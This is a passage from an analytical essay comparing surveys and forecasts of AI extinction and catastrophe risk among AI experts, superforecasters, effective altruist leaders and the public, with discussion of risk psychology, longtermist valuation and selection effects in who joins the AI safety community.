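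Participants first forecast alone and then worked in teams, over four stages. They wrote out their reasons, and the organisers rewarded them for good reasons and for predicting other people's answers. Participants therefore spent far longer on each forecast than people do in a survey, but this did little to bring the two sides' forecasts closer together.

The tournament counted an outcome as extinction only if AI killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive, so permanent disempowerment with a living population did not count. A catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity. The medians were as follows:

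| AI risk by the end of | Extinction: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts' probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, nearly 40 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100, although the 2030 figures are so small that the difference between them has little practical importance. The shrinking ratio suggests that the groups disagree partly about when powerful AI will arrive. A survey after the tournament tested this by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of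 extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. Under the same assumption, the superforecasters' estimate for 2200 was 3% and the experts' was 7%.

So if superforecasters knew that AGI was coming this century, they would give about half the experts' probability of extinction by 2200. Much of the eightfold gap therefore comes from the superforecasters' doubts about how soon AGI will arrive and how quickly it would kill people. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because only 23 experts answered the later survey and it used a looser definition of extinction than the tournament.

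Superforecasters also aren't the only skilled forecasters. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and build a track record, the forecast when Hadshar wrote was a 1.9% chance of extinction by 2100. That is between the estimates of the tournament's two groups, and somewhat closer to the experts' estimate.

### How many of the experts were effective altruists?

Many of the tournament's experts had some tie to effective altruism. The sample "drew heavily" from the movement, according to the tournament's full report as quoted in a reader's comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Going to one meetup doesn't make someone a member, but 42% is a very large share for a movement with a few thousand people involved.

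Grace and colleagues break down the forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 according to type of expert, which indirectly tests whether these ties mattered. The ranges show how much each median might have changed with a different sample of similar participants.

| Group | Median | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on existential risk in general (15 people) | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
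| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.38% | 0.1–0.75% |

Of the three expert groups, experts on existential risk in general gave the highest median estimate, and specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave the lowest. The general experts probably had the closest ties to effective altruism, since their field largely grew up around the movement, while the specialists work in older fields with their own institutions. We would expect this pattern if people with closer ties to the movement tended to give higher estimates, but the ranges overlap so much that it could also be chance.

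But the nuclear and biological specialists still gave about five times the superforecasters' median, and those two ranges don't overlap. Some of these specialists may also have had ties to effective altruism. If there were 80 experts, the 42% who had been to a meetup were about 34 people. Even if all 15 generalists were among them, so were about 19 of the other 65 experts, or nearly three in ten. We therefore can't learn from the tournament what experts with no connection to effective altruism would have said. Effective altruists probably raised the experts' median, but they are unlikely to account for the whole eightfold gap. They would have to be so numerous among the specialists that removing them would lower the experts' median to the superforecasters' level.

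The experts who stayed to the end may also have been unusually open to strange ideas, even if they had no ties to effective altruism or rationalism. A commenter on the same announcement notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. He suggests that an academic who spends months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is likely to have this openness. For superforecasters, a long forecasting contest is a normal hobby.

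Although the two sides disagreed about probabilities, they had similar priorities. When the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks and how they would assign 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only once, when they were asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these risks. So superforecasters who gave AI extinction a probability below 1% still thought the risk deserved more attention than it was getting, and could agree on where to spend extra money with a Summit guest whose p(doom) was 50 times higher.

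### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about a fairly modest disaster, a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

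This time the superforecasters gave the higher number, so they don't give low probabilities to everything alarming about AI. They may have noticed that the threshold of 50 deaths is low, since a failure in a hospital network or an air-traffic system could reach it. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. If such an event happened, both groups thought there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance it would come by 2035.

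The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe on the tournament's scale, and wanted two sets of forecasts. One assumed slow progress to 2030, with AI still only a capable assistant to human workers. The other assumed rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

| Catastrophe by the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
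|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the century and by more than twelve over the first few years. Both optimists and pessimists attributed this to governments and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected those accidents to lead to protective rules long before anything could kill 800 million people.

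The experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert separately, and the median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Most Summit guests expect AI to improve quickly (their median date for AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs was 2033), so some of their extra worry may come from their timelines. Within the group, though, people with earlier dates gave only slightly higher probabilities of disaster (the correlation was −0.25).

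Other questions covered outcomes well short of mass death. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the American or British government or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. If AI progress was rapid, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three would. These forecasts matter here because many longtermists would count a lasting dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Experts also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid.

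To compare the panel's catastrophe figures with those of 2022, we need to know how likely the experts think rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives a clue from an earlier round. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario had come closest to the truth. After a critic objected, the institute stopped presenting this as a plain probability, because predicting what other panellists will say is a different task from predicting what will happen. If we treat it as one anyway, and suppose that progress is otherwise slow, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 comes out at

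$$0.23 \times 10\% + 0.77 \times 2\% \approx 3.8\%.$$

The true figure should be somewhat higher, since progress could also fall between slow and rapid. Still, in 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave 12% to the same outcome by the same date without assuming anything about progress, while the 2026 experts went no higher than 10% even when told to assume the most dangerous scenario. Experts as a whole are unlikely to have become less worried during four years of extraordinary progress in AI. The difference more likely arose because the institute asked different people, and the tournament's small group of AI experts, only 30 of whom answered this question, was more worried than AI experts in general.

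Groups of experts can differ even more than this. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. Catastrophe here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If these risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

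$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%.$$

They aren't independent, so the implied probability is lower, but the estimate from LEAP's panel is still far below it. Combining the panel's 62% with the one-in-four chance of an early date gives only about 16% by 2031, for an event that needs to cause just 50 deaths. Part of the difference is that the 272 experts could count slow harm, such as unemployment and environmental damage, while LEAP's panel had to consider a single event. Even so, a critic who says that effective altruists are more worried than "the experts" should specify which experts.

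### The estimates side by side

| Group and date | Answers | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit guests, Feb 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | Summit organisers |
| AI researchers, Dec 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, Oct 2023 | 1,321 | Same | None | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
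| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 29 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | Same | 2100 | 0.38% | Hadshar |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 30 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | Same | 2100 | 2.13% | Hadshar |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | Not stated | Same, if AI progress is slow / rapid | 2100 | 2% / 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
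| LEAP experts / superforecasters, mid-2026 | Not stated | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% / 70% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The tournament's experts and superforecasters can be compared directly on either outcome, and the two years of AI Impacts' survey can be compared directly with each other. The Summit's guests can be compared loosely with AI researchers because the outcomes are similar. LEAP used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, but asked its experts to make an assumption about progress. The Summit's guests may have had mostly disempowerment in mind, which the tournament left out, so dividing their 25% by the superforecasters' 0.38% doesn't show that effective altruists are 66 times as worried.

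In the closest comparison, leaders in existential risk give a probability about two and a half times the AI researchers' median and a little less than twice their mean. If we convert the guests' 25% to about 6% for extinction, as above, their estimate is around 16 times the superforecasters'. That ratio could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but no reasonable conversion eliminates the gap.

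AI researchers also give much higher probabilities than superforecasters. Converting the researchers' 10% in the same way gives 2.5% for extinction, more than six times the superforecasters' figure. In ratio terms, the median researcher is closer to the median Summit guest than to the median superforecaster. So the two communities' leaders are unusual among people who know about AI, but less unusual than a comparison with superforecasters suggests. Which group we should trust is a separate question, since researchers may know more about AI, while superforecasters have better records on other subjects.

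The gap between community leaders and AI researchers may have narrowed a little since 2022. The researchers' median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but as we have seen, that took only a small change in the answers. The leaders' figure of 25% is close to what Bensinger found in 2021, though his respondents and questions were different. If the gap has narrowed, it is because the researchers' estimates rose.

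We can't tell whether superforecasters have come closer to experts on the probability of a global catastrophe, because the institute's account of the 2026 survey gives only the experts' medians for that. It gives the superforecasters' median for the event with 50 deaths, and the two groups now roughly agree about that event, but this isn't evidence that they have come closer on the larger one. The 800 million deaths in a global catastrophe are about 16 million times as many, and a forecaster who expects the smaller disaster may expect it to frighten governments into preventing the larger one.

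## Does the public worry less, or about other things?

Most Americans now tell pollsters they worry about AI threatening human survival, so in one sense effective altruists and rationalists are no longer unusual. But when asked to name possible causes of extinction, people think first of climate change and nuclear war, and few mention AI. Even fewer consider AI one of the country's most urgent issues. Most Americans also don't share the longtermist view that extinction would be far worse than a disaster with survivors.

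### When the pollster brings up extinction

In an October 2026 poll by ABC, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos, a third of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would cause human extinction (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, The Pulse of NH's copy of an ABC News story). Democrats (40%) were more likely to see a high risk of this than Republicans (24%). Many more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), or leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%).

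More people express concern when the question is milder. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Someone can be somewhat concerned about what could potentially happen without expecting it. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing it on their own. Both communities have mainly feared machines with goals of their own since Yudkowsky's early essays, so even the public's worry about AI and human survival is partly about a different danger.

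Two weeks earlier, the research firm Public First had asked 2,064 American adults a similar question for Politico. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds up the total of 63% to about two-thirds.

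The 17% is hard to take literally. Someone who is almost certain that AI will destroy humanity should have a p(doom) of at least 90%. Of the 59 leaders in existential risk who answered the Summit survey, only nine (15%) gave 70% or more. Taken literally, the two surveys would mean that extreme pessimism is more common among the American public than at a meeting of people who work on the problem. Many members of the public probably used "almost certainly" to express how strongly they felt.

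The timing probably raised the September figures too. The Blaze notes that Public First was polling while current and former Anthropic employees were in the headlines for warning that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown.

Many Americans were already worried about AI in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults that month how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried even more people. That 46% total isn't directly comparable with Quinnipiac's 73%, because Quinnipiac used a much weaker phrase, "could potentially threaten". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better comparison, between the company's own results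 in 2023 and 2026, and shows that worry has grown mostly among liberals. Their concern rose from 42% to 61%, while concern among conservatives hardly changed (45% in 2023, 44% in 2026).

Many Russians also worry about AI. In early November 2026, 59% of 1,800 Russian adults said that fears of AI escaping human control were justified, while 31% called them exaggerated, according to the newspaper report *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (Komsomolskaya Pravda, 2026). Only 18% called the fears definitely justified. Older Russians were the most likely to take them seriously (68% of those over 60, against 49% of those under 30). In the United States, young people think worst of AI. In the October poll, 65% of people under 30 said it was bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.

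### Worry that changes little

A quarter of registered American voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it among their two most important issues, according to a poll described in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 voters between 29 May and 3 June. Overall, 27 per cent said extinction because of AI was likely, and 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues.

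Voters who believe that AI will probably kill everyone seem hardly any more likely than others to prioritize AI as an issue. If 27% expected extinction and 25% expected it without prioritizing AI, only about 2% did both, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, the remaining 4% out of 73% prioritized AI, which is about 5%. Rounding could shift these percentages by a few points.

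Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Some voters may also have been thinking of a danger centuries away, or have doubted that politicians could do anything about it. Whatever the reason, a survey answer of this kind is much weaker evidence of worry than the same answer from someone who has changed careers because of the danger.

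Voters give AI more weight when they aren't limited to two issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters call AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections, which ranks it eleventh of 16 issues, far behind the economy (84%) and slightly ahead of environment and climate policy (41%). The question didn't mention extinction. Many of those voters may have had jobs or electricity bills in mind, and 61% of voters dislike political leaders who support building data centers nearby.

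Americans also rank AI high among their fears, but again mostly for other reasons. *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026) reports on Chapman University's annual fear survey, conducted in the spring. AI harming the political process came third, after corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Both ranked above climate change.

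### When nobody brings up AI

The clearest evidence of people's unprompted views about extinction comes from Britain. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Both work at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, and Moss also co-wrote the EA Survey report on causes, so they are unlikely to have wanted to find indifference to AI. They used a language model to sort the answers into categories, checked its sorting by hand, and weighted the results to match the British population.

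Respondents named climate change most often (58%), followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). AI was named by 9%, compared with 25% for asteroids, solar flares or other cosmic events. Elsey and Moss mention a similar earlier survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, in which about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, so Britain isn't an outlier.

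AI does better when it appears on a list. In 2023, when YouGov let Britons choose up to three causes of extinction from a set of options, about 17% chose AI. Climate change moved the other way, from 58% without a list to 38% with one. Elsey and Moss point out that nearly everyone in their own survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents chose only about two on average, so we would expect every percentage in YouGov's poll to be lower. Dividing by the number of answers per person makes the effect clearer. AI received about

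$$\frac{9\%}{3} = 3\% \quad\text{of the unprompted answers and}\quad \frac{17\%}{2} = 8.5\% \quad\text{of the choices from the list.}$$

Putting AI on the list nearly tripled its share, although about a year of news also separates the two surveys.

Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it listed, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and lose that fear when the pollster treats it as a normal answer. Neither can explain the whole gap between 9% and 73%, because the questions also measure different things. In the open question, people name only their top three causes, so it misses anyone who thinks AI is a serious danger but the fourth most likely cause. When asked how concerned they are, people can say they are very concerned about every item.

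"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Someone who says she is concerned may mean that she thinks extinction is fairly likely, or only that it would be dreadful, however unlikely it is.

The British answers date from the summer of 2024. If the same question were asked after the alarms of 2026, probably more than 9% of people would name AI, but the share would have to be several times 9% to match the share naming climate change.

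Surveys don't show whether the public gives a higher or lower probability of extinction from AI than effective altruists do, because the public's answers vary too much between surveys and question formats. Elsey and Moss cite an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. The Summit leaders' 25%, as we saw, might correspond to about 6% for extinction alone. At face value, the median American's estimate was more than twice as high as the leaders'. But Karger's team got a median of 2% from the public for nearly the same question, and one in 30 million after changing the format. In the 2026 expert panel, members of the public gave a lower probability than the experts to an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths.

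### The order of risks

Rankings are probably more reliable than these probabilities, because people who can't tell one in a thousand from one in a million may still know which of two dangers seems more likely to them. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gives the best-known estimates from inside effective altruism, including a one in six total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The table compares some of his estimates for individual risks with the British answers and with those in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which 1,128 American citizens chose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list.

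| Risk | Ord's estimate | Britons naming it unprompted (Elsey and Moss) | Americans choosing it from a list (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 9% | 16% |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 if engineered, 1 in 10,000 if natural | 37% | 26% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 42% | 55% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 58% | 34% |
| Asteroids and similar | 1 in 1,000,000 | 25% | 22% |

The percentages are shares of people, so they can't be compared directly with Ord's probabilities, but Ord's ranking of the risks is almost the reverse of the public's. Ord thought AI was a hundred times as dangerous as climate change and a hundred thousand times as dangerous as an asteroid, while both publics chose asteroids more often than AI. Ord and the public are closest on pandemics, though Ord worries almost entirely about engineered diseases, and most of the public probably had something like Covid-19 in mind.

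Limiting people to three choices can distort such comparisons, because anyone who doesn't choose climate change has an extra choice for something else. In the American poll, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. Republicans may therefore have chosen AI more often without finding it more threatening. Elsey and Moss noticed the same possibility among supporters of Reform, a right-wing British party, who mentioned climate change less than other voters and AI slightly more.

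Distortion of this kind can't reverse the whole order, though. Ord was much less worried than the public about climate change causing extinction. He expected global warming to do great harm, but found it hard to see how even extreme warming would kill everyone or make recovery impossible. He also thought it could raise other risks, for instance by straining relations between nuclear powers. Many members of the public may not distinguish great harm from extinction or permanent collapse. Asked to name three things that could end humanity, someone might list the three biggest global problems she can think of.

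Ordinary members, like Ord, have ranked climate change below AI in recent editions of the EA Survey, although the survey measures priorities, which are slightly different from estimates of risk. Effective altruists usually prefer causes where extra money would make a large difference, and governments and companies already spend enormous sums on clean energy. A member could therefore think climate change very dangerous and still give it a low rating. That doesn't explain Ord's one in a thousand, which is an estimate of risk and takes no account of spending.

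The pattern is the same for nuclear war, which is a clear example of a technological catastrophe. The American public ranks it first, while Ord gives it the same one-in-a-thousand chance as climate change, again because he doubts that it would kill everybody. So the claim that effective altruists are more worried about technological catastrophe is too broad. They worry more about AI and engineered diseases, but less about other products of technology as causes of extinction.

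Until recently, many people didn't think of technology as the main danger. In a YouGov poll of 1,747 British adults (2022), 51% thought an extinction event was more likely to have an environmental cause, such as climate change or an asteroid, and 27% chose technology, such as AI or nuclear weapons. Ord would very confidently choose technology. AI's place on the British list has changed since it was first included. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that only 5% chose AI in 2016.

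### Is it technology in general?

If effective altruists and rationalists were nervous about new technology in general, we would expect them to oppose nuclear power, genetically modified crops and experimental medicine too. Very little survey data exists on whether they do. The EA Survey has questions about causes, and questions about the two communities' attitudes to technology are usually about AI. A few well-designed questions in the survey's next edition could settle this question.

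The indirect evidence suggests that effective altruists and rationalists aren't technophobes. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $17.5 million to Target Malaria, which is trying to develop mosquitoes with a genetic change that spreads through wild populations and reduces their numbers. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has recommended groups that promote advanced nuclear reactors. During the Covid-19 pandemic many effective altruists supported 1Day Sooner, which campaigned for trials that would deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to test vaccines faster. These are the choices of funders and activists, and a typical member might be more cautious, but a community that feared technology in general would be unlikely to fund the release of genetically modified insects.

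History also supports this. Yudkowsky founded his institute to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human machines, and several of the early writers on existential risk were transhumanists. They became afraid of AI but stayed enthusiastic about most other inventions.

The public also worries about some technologies more than others. Marketplace reports that Americans are more hopeful than afraid about new ways to produce clean energy and medical advances that would lengthen life, but more afraid than hopeful about genetically engineered babies and companies using technology to monitor employees. In another survey, YouGov found that 41% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race. The share was 43% among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, so working with technology doesn't seem to remove this worry.

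### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists have studied for decades why the public fears some technologies more than specialists do. Paul Slovic summarised the main results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. Most of these qualities fell into two groups. The first, which he called dread, includes whether a hazard seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the risk. The second, unknown risk, includes whether a hazard is new, invisible, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by science. Dread mattered most, and the more of it a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

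When the researchers asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power 1st and X-rays 22nd. A small group of risk experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th. The experts' rankings followed fairly closely the number of deaths each item was expected to cause in a year.

Mistaken numbers don't fully explain the lay groups' views. In an earlier study by Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, lay people thought that nuclear power killed very few people in an average year but rated it extremely risky, largely because they could imagine a terrible accident. Slovic concluded that the public means more by "risk" than annual deaths, and that experts shouldn't dismiss the difference as ignorance.

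AI scores highly on both of Slovic's factors. It is new, few people understand how it works, and the disasters people imagine are uncontrollable and fatal. His theory therefore predicts that the public will be more alarmed about it than specialists are. General attitudes fit this prediction. O'Donovan and colleagues found that the British public is much more likely than AI researchers to think that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The Chapman survey also found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. David Brancaccio, the Marketplace correspondent who described the result, couldn't tell whether familiarity had reassured them or whether enthusiasts use AI more in the first place.

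Many effective altruists and rationalists know a great deal about AI and use it constantly, yet they worry more about extinction than most researchers do. The little evidence we have suggests that they aren't unusually afraid of nuclear power or genetic engineering, which many people dread. This counts against the idea that they feel the same dread as everyone else and have found sophisticated arguments for it.

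Another reading seems more plausible to me. The experts in Slovic's studies could rely on death statistics, but there are none for human extinction. Someone who thinks like those experts, and multiplies deaths by probability, has to estimate the probability herself, and nobody can check her estimate. When eight billion people could die, even a small probability gives an alarming number of expected deaths. She ends up worried about the same sort of catastrophic hazard as the lay groups, but through arithmetic. Dread could still influence the probability she picks.

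### How bad would extinction be?

Two people can agree about the probability of a disaster and disagree about how much it matters. Take the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100, the lowest of the main estimates. With about 8 billion people alive,

$$0.0038 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \approx 30{,}000{,}000$$

expected deaths, before we count anyone who isn't born yet. Spread over the 78 years between the forecast and 2100, this is about 390,000 a year, somewhat below the roughly 600,000 people whom malaria kills annually. So a person who accepts the superforecasters' number and cares only about people alive today could reasonably treat AI as a problem on the scale of malaria.

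Whether she should give money to it depends on whether the money would help. Suppose that a billion dollars lowered the risk by one hundredth, from 0.38% to 0.3762%. That would save about 300,000 lives in expectation, at around $3,300 each, which is close to what GiveWell estimates for its best charities. But malaria nets have been tested in decades of trials, and we have no comparable evidence on how a billion dollars would affect the risk of extinction.

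If the same person also counts future generations, using Matheny's figure of $10^{16}$ future people, the expected loss at 0.38% rises from 30 million lives to 38 trillion, over a million times as many. The estimated gap in probability between the Summit's leaders and the superforecasters was a factor of about 16. Counting future people can therefore change a person's priorities far more than accepting the leaders' probability instead of the superforecasters'. Much of the difference in priorities between longtermists and the public could exist even if both groups agreed on the probabilities.

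*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, tested whether the public takes future people into account, with 2,507 participants from the British and American public and a group of British students. In a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and extinction.

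If only people alive today count, the step from no catastrophe to one that kills 6.4 billion people is worse than the step from there to extinction, which kills the remaining 1.6 billion. If people who might live later also count, the second step is vastly worse, because survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild. In the American sample, fewer than a quarter of participants thought the second step was worse. Most people wanted to prevent extinction, but they didn't regard it as uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. Most of the surveyed people who work to reduce existential risk did regard it as uniquely bad.

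Several changes to the question moved ordinary people towards the longtermist answer. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to between 40% and 50% when the victims were zebras instead of humans, when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and when the researchers reminded participants to think about the long-term consequences. It rose to about three-quarters when the researchers told participants that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. Schubert and his co-authors infer that people usually concentrate on the immediate deaths and suffering. Sterilisation removes most of that suffering, which makes the loss of the future easier to see.

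This suggests that the public and longtermists differ partly in what they pay attention to. Later work by Caviola supports that. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), he and three colleagues found that people considered it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. Someone with those views has some reason to regret the billions who would never be born, even if she doesn't think of them when she imagines a catastrophe. But participants also thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy people before its existence is good overall, so they wouldn't necessarily agree that a future with more people is better.

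Matthew Coleman, Caviola and two colleagues then asked how much priority people think preventing human extinction should have. Their five studies, reported in *How Important is the End of Humanity?* (2023), had 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing it. But they thought the chance would have to be about 30% before prevention became the highest priority, and at 5% they treated it as one important issue among several.

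That 5% is close to the estimates that AI researchers and some effective altruists give for AI, and a longtermist would regard it as an emergency. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, a strong longtermist might still put preventing extinction first, while the typical participant would need a probability almost 80 times as high. The participants' view also seems fairly stable. In the 2019 experiments, reminding people of the long term changed how bad they thought extinction was, but when Coleman's team gave people arguments for making its prevention a higher priority, their judgements hardly moved.

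## Does the gap come from who joins or from what members learn?

The leaders of the two communities give a higher probability of disaster than AI researchers do. This could be because a group that forms around a worry attracts people who already have it, in which case nobody in either community need have changed their mind. Or members may have learnt something, from arguments or from evidence, that would also worry outsiders who learnt it. Outsiders have little reason to adopt an opinion that members brought with them, but more reason if members reached it by learning.

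### A gap without any change of mind

Suppose 10,000 researchers have fixed opinions about the chance of an AI catastrophe. A community for people who work on AI safety then opens, and the more worried researchers are more likely to join.

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Share who join | Joiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,000 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 2% | 50 |
| 50% | 500 | 20% | 100 |

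The median among all the researchers is 1% and the mean is 5.7%. Among the 157 joiners the median is 50%, and the mean is

$$\frac{7 \times 1\% + 50 \times 10\% + 100 \times 50\%}{157} \approx 35\%.$$

Judged by the medians, the community is fifty times as worried as the profession. Nobody in the example has changed their mind, so the gap doesn't come from members being persuaded by a charismatic leader or by what they read. Most of the very worried researchers (400 of the 500) never joined.

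The size of the gap depends on the joining rates, and we don't know the real ones. People may not need such high estimates to join. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal 2019) describes a conversation with Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley and a prominent effective altruist, who saw a 90% chance that AI would be safe without any extra effort. Bergal found this unusually high, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy pointed out that a 10% chance of catastrophe is plenty to bring someone into the field. If the researchers who say 50% joined at the same 2% rate as those who say 10%, the community would have 67 members, with a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 15%.

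AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 gives a rough idea of how much selection the real gap requires. In that survey 26% of AI researchers gave a probability of at least 25%. A group recruited from these researchers has a median of 25% or more once half its members come from that 26%. If the worried quarter are $k$ times as likely to join as everyone else, this happens when

$$0.26k = 0.74, \quad\text{so}\quad k \approx 2.8.$$

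The median guest at the Summit on Existential Security said 25%. If the most worried quarter of researchers were about three times as likely as the rest to attend such a meeting, the median would be the same without any learning. That is a modest bias for a gathering about existential risk, especially one whose organisers chose guests partly for their views. It is a weaker explanation for why none of the 59 guests answered below 5%. For selection to explain that too, people with very low estimates must hardly ever take up this work, which wouldn't be surprising.

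But this kind of selection doesn't explain why AI researchers give higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters do. Few people study machine learning because they expect it to cause a catastrophe.

### Who stays for the whole argument

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* quotes the economist Philip Trammell's description of a slower filter. Someone hears a first round of arguments for an unusual claim and loses interest if they don't impress her. If they do, she raises objections, a believer answers them, and she decides again whether to continue. How convincing she finds each round depends partly on how strong the arguments are and partly on chance.

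Suppose there are five rounds of argument and 70% of listeners find each one convincing. Of 1,000 people who start, 700 go on to the second round, 490 to the third, 343 to the fourth and 240 to the fifth, and 168 accept the whole case. These 168 can truthfully say that everyone who heard all the arguments and accepted each in turn is a believer, and that any given sceptic rejected a step that most listeners accept. But more than four-fifths of those who started were not convinced. A reader of *But have they engaged with the arguments?*, a LessWrong post about Trammell's model, thought the result would be much the same without the strict order, if people sampled all the arguments at different speeds and lost patience with the subject as a whole.

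The same selection happens when a claim is true. Nearly everyone who finishes a course in general relativity believes the theory, and the students who gave up halfway are no evidence against it. So the fact that the people who know the case for AI risk best tend to believe it doesn't tell us much about whether the case is right.

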